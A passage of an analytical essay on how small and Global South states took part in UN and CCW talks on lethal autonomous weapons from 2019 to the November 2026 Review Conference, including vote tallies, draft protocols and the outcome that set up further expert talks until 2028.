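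Each of the ten had a single diplomat in Geneva for all disarmament subjects. One of these diplomats recalled that a delegate from an arms-producing country, assuming that every country divided the group's report among specialists, asked which paragraph they were responsible for. This diplomat had to read the whole report alone. Another said that delegations like theirs could not bring even one expert, let alone eight, from the capital, which was often a flight of 12 hours or more away.

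Most small states of the Global South also had no national policy on the technology for their diplomats to follow. The diplomats had to teach themselves the subject and then persuade a government preoccupied with debt or insurgency that it mattered. One diplomat, whose country concentrated on nuclear disarmament, called even thinking about autonomous weapons "far-fetched". A call like Garcia's might change a minister's mind, but the state would still need money for a lawyer to follow the talks.

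Poor countries also have reasons to keep quiet. Some interviewees said small states avoided raising certain points about autonomous weapons in exchange for support on trade and development. During one session, a diplomat told Bhila that their country was waiting to see what its "partners" thought. Bhila took this to mean China and Russia.

Small delegations have had some influence. Palestine's delegation was one woman, and another diplomat told Bhila that the US delegation took her arguments very seriously and met her informally. In 2020 Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began presenting joint positions, and by 2024 their group had fifteen members. Ten were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and the others were Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The members pooled their expertise and argued that human control was valuable in itself, whether or not a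 machine could comply with international humanitarian law.

Bhila credits the group's draft protocol with making the big powers write their own ideas as draft articles, the format of a legal text. One diplomat interpreted this as "the American way of extending their hand", but the concession was mostly about format. The draft articles that the United States and six allies submitted still relied on national procedures to ensure that weapons complied with the law.

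### The weaknesses of the draft protocol

Zaidan and Cunha make a similar complaint about the developing countries' own draft protocol, whose sponsors in 2023 included Argentina, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone. The draft covered transparency, compliance and the review of new weapons, but it left each state to apply these provisions internally and share information about its reviews "on a voluntary basis". Zaidan and Cunha wanted more on sanctions and mutual verification, and argue that vague rules favour the countries with the most advanced technology, which then decide how much risk is acceptable.

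Suppose a small state joins such a protocol and suspects that its neighbour's new drones choose their own targets. The neighbour reviews its own drones, finds them lawful and declines to share the details. The small state can complain but has no right to inspect anything. A great power in the same position could investigate with its satellites and spies, so the lack of verification hurts weak states most.

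Hoppenbrouwers treats the same draft as part of the small states' push for strict rules. Both descriptions can be right, since a treaty can ban a weapon and still leave every government to police itself. Verification would also be hard to design, because autonomy may depend on software that an inspector cannot see from outside. Demanding inspections would make it even harder to win over the states whose consent the CCW requires.

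Zaidan and Cunha also seem to criticize the draft for a clause protecting every state's right to develop and use new technologies for peaceful purposes. The clause is close to what Garcia asked for. But civilian and military AI have so much in common that a government could use a broadly worded right to civilian AI as cover for military AI.

### Garcia's 2025 answer

In his 2025 article, Garcia replies to the objection that the Global South is too divided to act by saying that its members share concerns despite their differences. His examples include poverty, exclusion from decisions, and the concentration of data and computing infrastructure in a few hands. He mentions the militarisation of AI only in passing.

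Garcia's reply is convincing against the claim that the term "Global South" is meaningless. It is less convincing on weapons, because countries with the same concern can draw opposite conclusions from it. Costa Rica and India both have reason to worry about depending on foreign military technology, but Costa Rica has no army and looks to international law for its security, while India develops its own systems. The two could easily vote together for wider access to computing power, since one country's gain need not harm the other. Agreeing on weapons is harder, because the systems India builds for its own security may make Pakistan feel less safe.

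Garcia offers a more useful idea for this debate, a "balance of players" that depends on the issue rather than a fixed balance of power among nations. For autonomous weapons, this would mean working with any willing partner, including Austria and New Zealand, without waiting for India to agree. Such a coalition can win votes in the General Assembly. It cannot force a treaty through the CCW, but even a completely united Global South could not, because one outside power could still block it. Garcia also warns that powerful states may reject agreements they did not help negotiate, which is a reason to hesitate before leaving them out.

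Garcia also advised foreign ministries to appoint a technology envoy, build a core team of specialists and write a strategy for them to follow. This would help with the lack of expertise and policy that Bhila's interviewees described. But a ministry with one person in Geneva covering every disarmament subject may not be able to afford a specialist team. The fifteen-country group found a cheaper solution by sharing the experts its members already had.

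## How the paper was received and what the UN talks produced, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, developing countries did much of what Garcia had asked of them, but there is no evidence that his paper was the reason. Few people appear to have written about it. A web search for its title found no work that cites it, and no UN document, government submission or campaign text is known to mention it. Scholarly databases may list a few citations that a general search misses.

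### Citations, shared arguments and influence

Some later citations of "Garcia" are not to the 2019 paper. Soliman (2025) argues that stable arrangements for military AI need the perspectives of the Global South, which is close to Eugenio Garcia's case, but the Garcia he cites is Denise Garcia, who also writes about military AI, for her 2023 book *The AI Military Race*. Zaidan and Cunha cite Eugenio Garcia, but for his 2022 paper.

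Others have made Garcia's arguments without any sign of having read him. Palestine's 2024 warning about tests on the Global South resembles the "testing ground" remark in his essay for Beyond the Horizon, but a diplomat who borrowed the idea would more likely have found it there than in the 2019 paper. Palestinians also had a more obvious source, since Israel was using AI to help select targets in Gaza.

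Garcia's fear that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start also appears in a UN resolution, which the General Assembly's First Committee adopted on 6 November 2025. The resolution lists "lowering the threshold for" conflicts among its concerns, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Heyns had raised the same worry in his 2013 report, and campaigners had repeated it for years, so delegates could have drafted that line without Garcia's work.

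Proving influence would take more direct evidence, such as a diplomat's recollection that the paper changed a government's position, or a statement that repeated one of the paper's distinctive phrases. Brazil is the natural place to look, because Garcia works for its foreign ministry and it became a leader in the push for a treaty. But Brazil, Austria and Chile had already proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument in 2018, a year before the paper, and none of Garcia's known postings since then has been in disarmament. He may have been expressing a view already common among Brazilian diplomats.

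### Regional declarations and General Assembly votes

Many developing countries first took a public position through regional declarations. Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 and called for the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration that September, and West African states followed with the Freetown Communiqué in April 2024. A regional text helps a government that has no national policy on autonomous weapons, because its one diplomat in Geneva can cite a position the government has already endorsed.

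A few countries did a lot of this work. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, which hosted the Belén and Freetown meetings, also sponsored the 2023 draft protocol in the experts group.

Supporters of new rules had an easier time in the General Assembly, where decisions do not need consensus. The First Committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Stop Killer Robots reports the later results in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The number of opponents in 2026 comes from Løvold.

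| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Talks in New York open to every UN member |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | That the CCW complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | The start of negotiations |

The vote totals barely changed, but some of the countries voting no were different by 2026. India, Mali and Niger joined Russia and Belarus in voting against the 2023 resolution, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023*. By 2026 India, Mali and Niger had stopped voting no, although they may have abstained. The United States, which had supported the first resolution, had started voting no, and its opposition matters far more to a treaty's prospects than the votes of Mali and Niger.

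Small differences between the vote totals are weak evidence of differences in opinion, because the totals depend partly on which delegations are present. In 2024 support rose from 161 votes in the committee to 166 in the full Assembly. The extra votes came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. All five are developing countries, and a small mission can easily miss a committee vote.

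The full Assembly adopted the 2023 text that December as resolution 78/241, with 152 votes in favor. It led to the Secretary-General's 2024 report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which covers definitions, risks and possible benefits. The 2024 resolution did more for the countries Garcia had in mind because it set up talks in New York that were the first open to every UN member on equal terms, including Global South states outside the CCW.

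### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

In December 2024 the General Assembly took up the wider subject in Garcia's title, which none of these resolutions covered, in a separate resolution (79/239) on AI in the military domain. The Secretary-General reported on governments' views in 2025. This wider subject includes decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven.

The First Committee approved a second resolution on military AI in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* contrasts this with a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which passed the same day by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Governments were evidently more willing to discuss military AI in general than to endorse a text about its most dangerous use.

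Even the widely supported resolution called for little. When the Netherlands introduced it, with 63 co-sponsors, its delegate said the main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Netherlands did not "presume a fixed endpoint" for the process. The forum that best matches Garcia's subject has so far produced reports and conversations, but no draft rules for developing countries to amend.

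### The experts' text of September 2026

Draft rules did exist in Geneva. In 2023 the members of the CCW told the experts group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In practice, this meant writing the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be binding. The group had until the Review Conference at the end of 2026, though its members wanted it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, the Dutch chair welcomed the group's first three-year mandate, saying it would let the group concentrate on the substance.

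Procedure still hampered the annual meetings that supervise the group. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers, so the members could meet only informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). A year later, with a Ugandan presiding, they skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

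The chair kept revising a "rolling text" of the elements. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This is broader than the kind of definition China prefers, because it could include much simpler weapons as well as ones that learn or set their own goals. It excludes software that only recommends targets. The agreement was provisional, since the text opens by stating that no part had reached consensus until every part had.

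Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly in 2026. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), over 40 states supported this when the March session opened and over 70 when it closed. African states accounted for much of the increase. By September, Automated Decision Research counted 76 supporters, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Brazil's joint statement now had the backing of 47 countries, up from 42 a year earlier.

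Automated Decision Research also counted who spoke, which is a fairer test of Garcia's call than a list of signatures. In March, 49 countries made statements for themselves or for a group. The five that spoke at least ten times were Brazil, Pakistan, Russia, Austria and the United States. India, Cuba, Mexico, Colombia and Panama spoke at least five times. Automated Decision Research names no African country among the most active speakers, so the continent took part mainly through the African Group's statements. At the final session, where the UN group settled its text, the three most active countries were Russia, the United States and South Korea.

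The experts adopted their report by consensus on Friday 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's remarks to the conference's preparatory committee. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. It was an achievement for a group that had disagreed about definitions in 2019. However, the 76 states had declared their support for drafts under discussion before the final session, and that support did not automatically extend to every change made during the last week.

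### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. The experts' mandate was ending, so without a new decision the CCW would have had no group working on autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In a video message, he asked the delegates for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

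Brazil and the six other countries leading the push for a treaty proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that a large majority supported them. If all 98 belonged to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its members.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR, describes how Russia then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued the talks informally to get around the veto. Excluding observers is a particular problem for the Global South, because states that have not joined the CCW can normally attend only as observers.

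The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command at the Pentagon the month before, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The Austrian newspaper Heute, in *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), also named India as an opponent, along with the United States, Russia and Israel. Within Europe, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and voluntary parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

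In the final hours, Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their position. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

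The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. According to Politico, the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Conference president Julien Thöni, a Swiss diplomat, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate" instead (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

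The experts group's 2021 mandate was already to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), so the word "elaborate" is weak evidence of progress. Its object, however, has changed from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. Governments have committed themselves a little further each time to producing a document, though never to being bound by it.

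The small states got more of what they wanted in the likely contents than in the legal form. Thöni expected the next stage to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation, as small states had been asking. The emphasis on humanitarian law suits India better than Garcia, who had wanted human rights to be central as well. The conference chose a two-year timeline, while the treaty's supporters had wanted one year and the United States five.

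The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) described the result as an agreement to start drafting that fell well short of a binding ban. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might focus on its shortcomings. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking while the weapons "enable atrocities".

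The campaigners have the stronger argument on speed, since armies will go on deploying new systems until 2028 without any new legal restriction. But it is less clear that Brazil and its partners should have held out. Refusing a compromise would not have made Russia give way, and it might have ended the CCW talks. The alternative was to negotiate a treaty elsewhere by majority, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions after the CCW failed to ban them. Such a treaty could have been stricter and quicker, but probably without Russia, the United States, Israel or India. By accepting the deal, Brazil kept those countries in the talks, where they can still block whatever the experts bring back in 2028.
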